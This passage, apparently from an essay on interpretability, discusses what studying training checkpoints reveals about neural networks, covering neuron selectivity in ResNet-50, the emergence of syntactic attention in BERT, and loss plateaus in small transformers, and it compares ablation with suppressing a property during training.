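The weakest evidence is for the claim that the selective neurons are left over from the surge. In the two smaller networks, selectivity surged only in modules 6 and 7, yet their modules 4 and 5 ended with about the same average selectivity as those in ResNet-50, between 0.2 and 0.3. If modules 4 and 5 can reach that level without a surge, their selectivity in ResNet-50 may not be left over from one. Ordinary training may produce some selective neurons whether or not the network has used them as a shortcut. Ranadive and colleagues also trained with weight decay, which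 makes some vestiges less likely.

The networks trained with the penalty for only their first four epochs could provide a direct test. If selectivity in their earlier modules returned to its usual level after the penalty ended, it could not be a remnant of the early surge, because the penalty had prevented that surge. If it stayed low, the case that it is normally a vestige of the surge would be much stronger. Researchers could also follow individual neurons to see whether those that are selective at the end were also selective in the first epoch.

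For modules 4 to 6, studying training did not change the account of how the finished network works. Ablation had already shown that the network makes little use of its most selective neurons, so someone without checkpoints could have avoided treating them as the key to its decisions. The training history suggested why those neurons are there, which is that they are remnants of early training. This explanation is plausible for module 6, where the smaller networks had a surge too, but doubtful for modules 4 and 5. In module 7 the selective neurons are not remnants, so the explanation does not hold for every module.

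Ablating a neuron tests whether this network relies on it, whereas suppressing selectivity from epoch 5 tests whether a network can learn to manage without selectivity, since it has the rest of training to find another method. The two results can differ because a network might rely heavily on something it could easily have learned to replace.

### Delaying syntactic attention

The early structure is more clearly useful in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in words hidden from a text. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. During training, some of its attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure.

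It appears abruptly, at the same time as a steep fall in the loss. Soon afterwards the model becomes much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in difficult cases. This order suggests that syntactic attention leads to grammatical ability but, as with the changes in Pythia, does not prove it. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the training loss to discourage syntactic attention, for different lengths of time:

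- When they suppressed it throughout training, the model did not develop its usual grammatical ability.
- When they suppressed it briefly at the start and then stopped, the model formed syntactic attention later and ended up better overall than one trained normally.

The first result is good evidence that BERT needs syntactic attention to learn grammar in the usual way, though a penalty on attention could also impair grammar by interfering with something else. It does not show that the finished model still uses syntactic attention to judge sentences. A structure needed during development may matter less afterwards. For example, an embryo may die without the mesh of muscle in its heart, but the proportion of mesh hardly matters in an adult.

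The second result reveals more about the finished model. Chen and colleagues interpret it as a case of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple strategies first. Syntactic attention is a fairly simple strategy that competes with others, and a model that can't use it at first has time to develop some of them. If this interpretation is right, a normally trained BERT lacks something useful because syntactic attention crowded it out. Researchers couldn't discover this by ablating BERT's heads, because ablation can only remove what is there. They would have to alter the training of a second model and compare the two finished models.

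Suppressing a property early in training can hurt or help a network. Suppressing selectivity at the start slowed ResNet-50's learning, while briefly suppressing syntactic attention at the start improved BERT. What a network learns first may therefore be a foundation for later learning, a temporary shortcut or an obstacle, and checkpoints alone would look much the same in each case.

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) examines what precedes such a sudden improvement. Gopalani and Hu trained small language-model-style networks on simple algorithmic tasks, in which the loss barely changes for a long time and then falls steeply. During the plateau, the networks often developed a partial solution but tended to repeat the same output, and their internal representations of different tokens became nearly identical. The networks were slowly learning where to direct their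 attention, and intervening on attention changed how long the plateau lasted. The intervention gives stronger evidence of cause than the order of events does, and it explains why the improvement is sudden. The finished network solves the task the same way however long the plateau lasted, unless the intervention also changes the solution, which researchers would have to check in the finished network.
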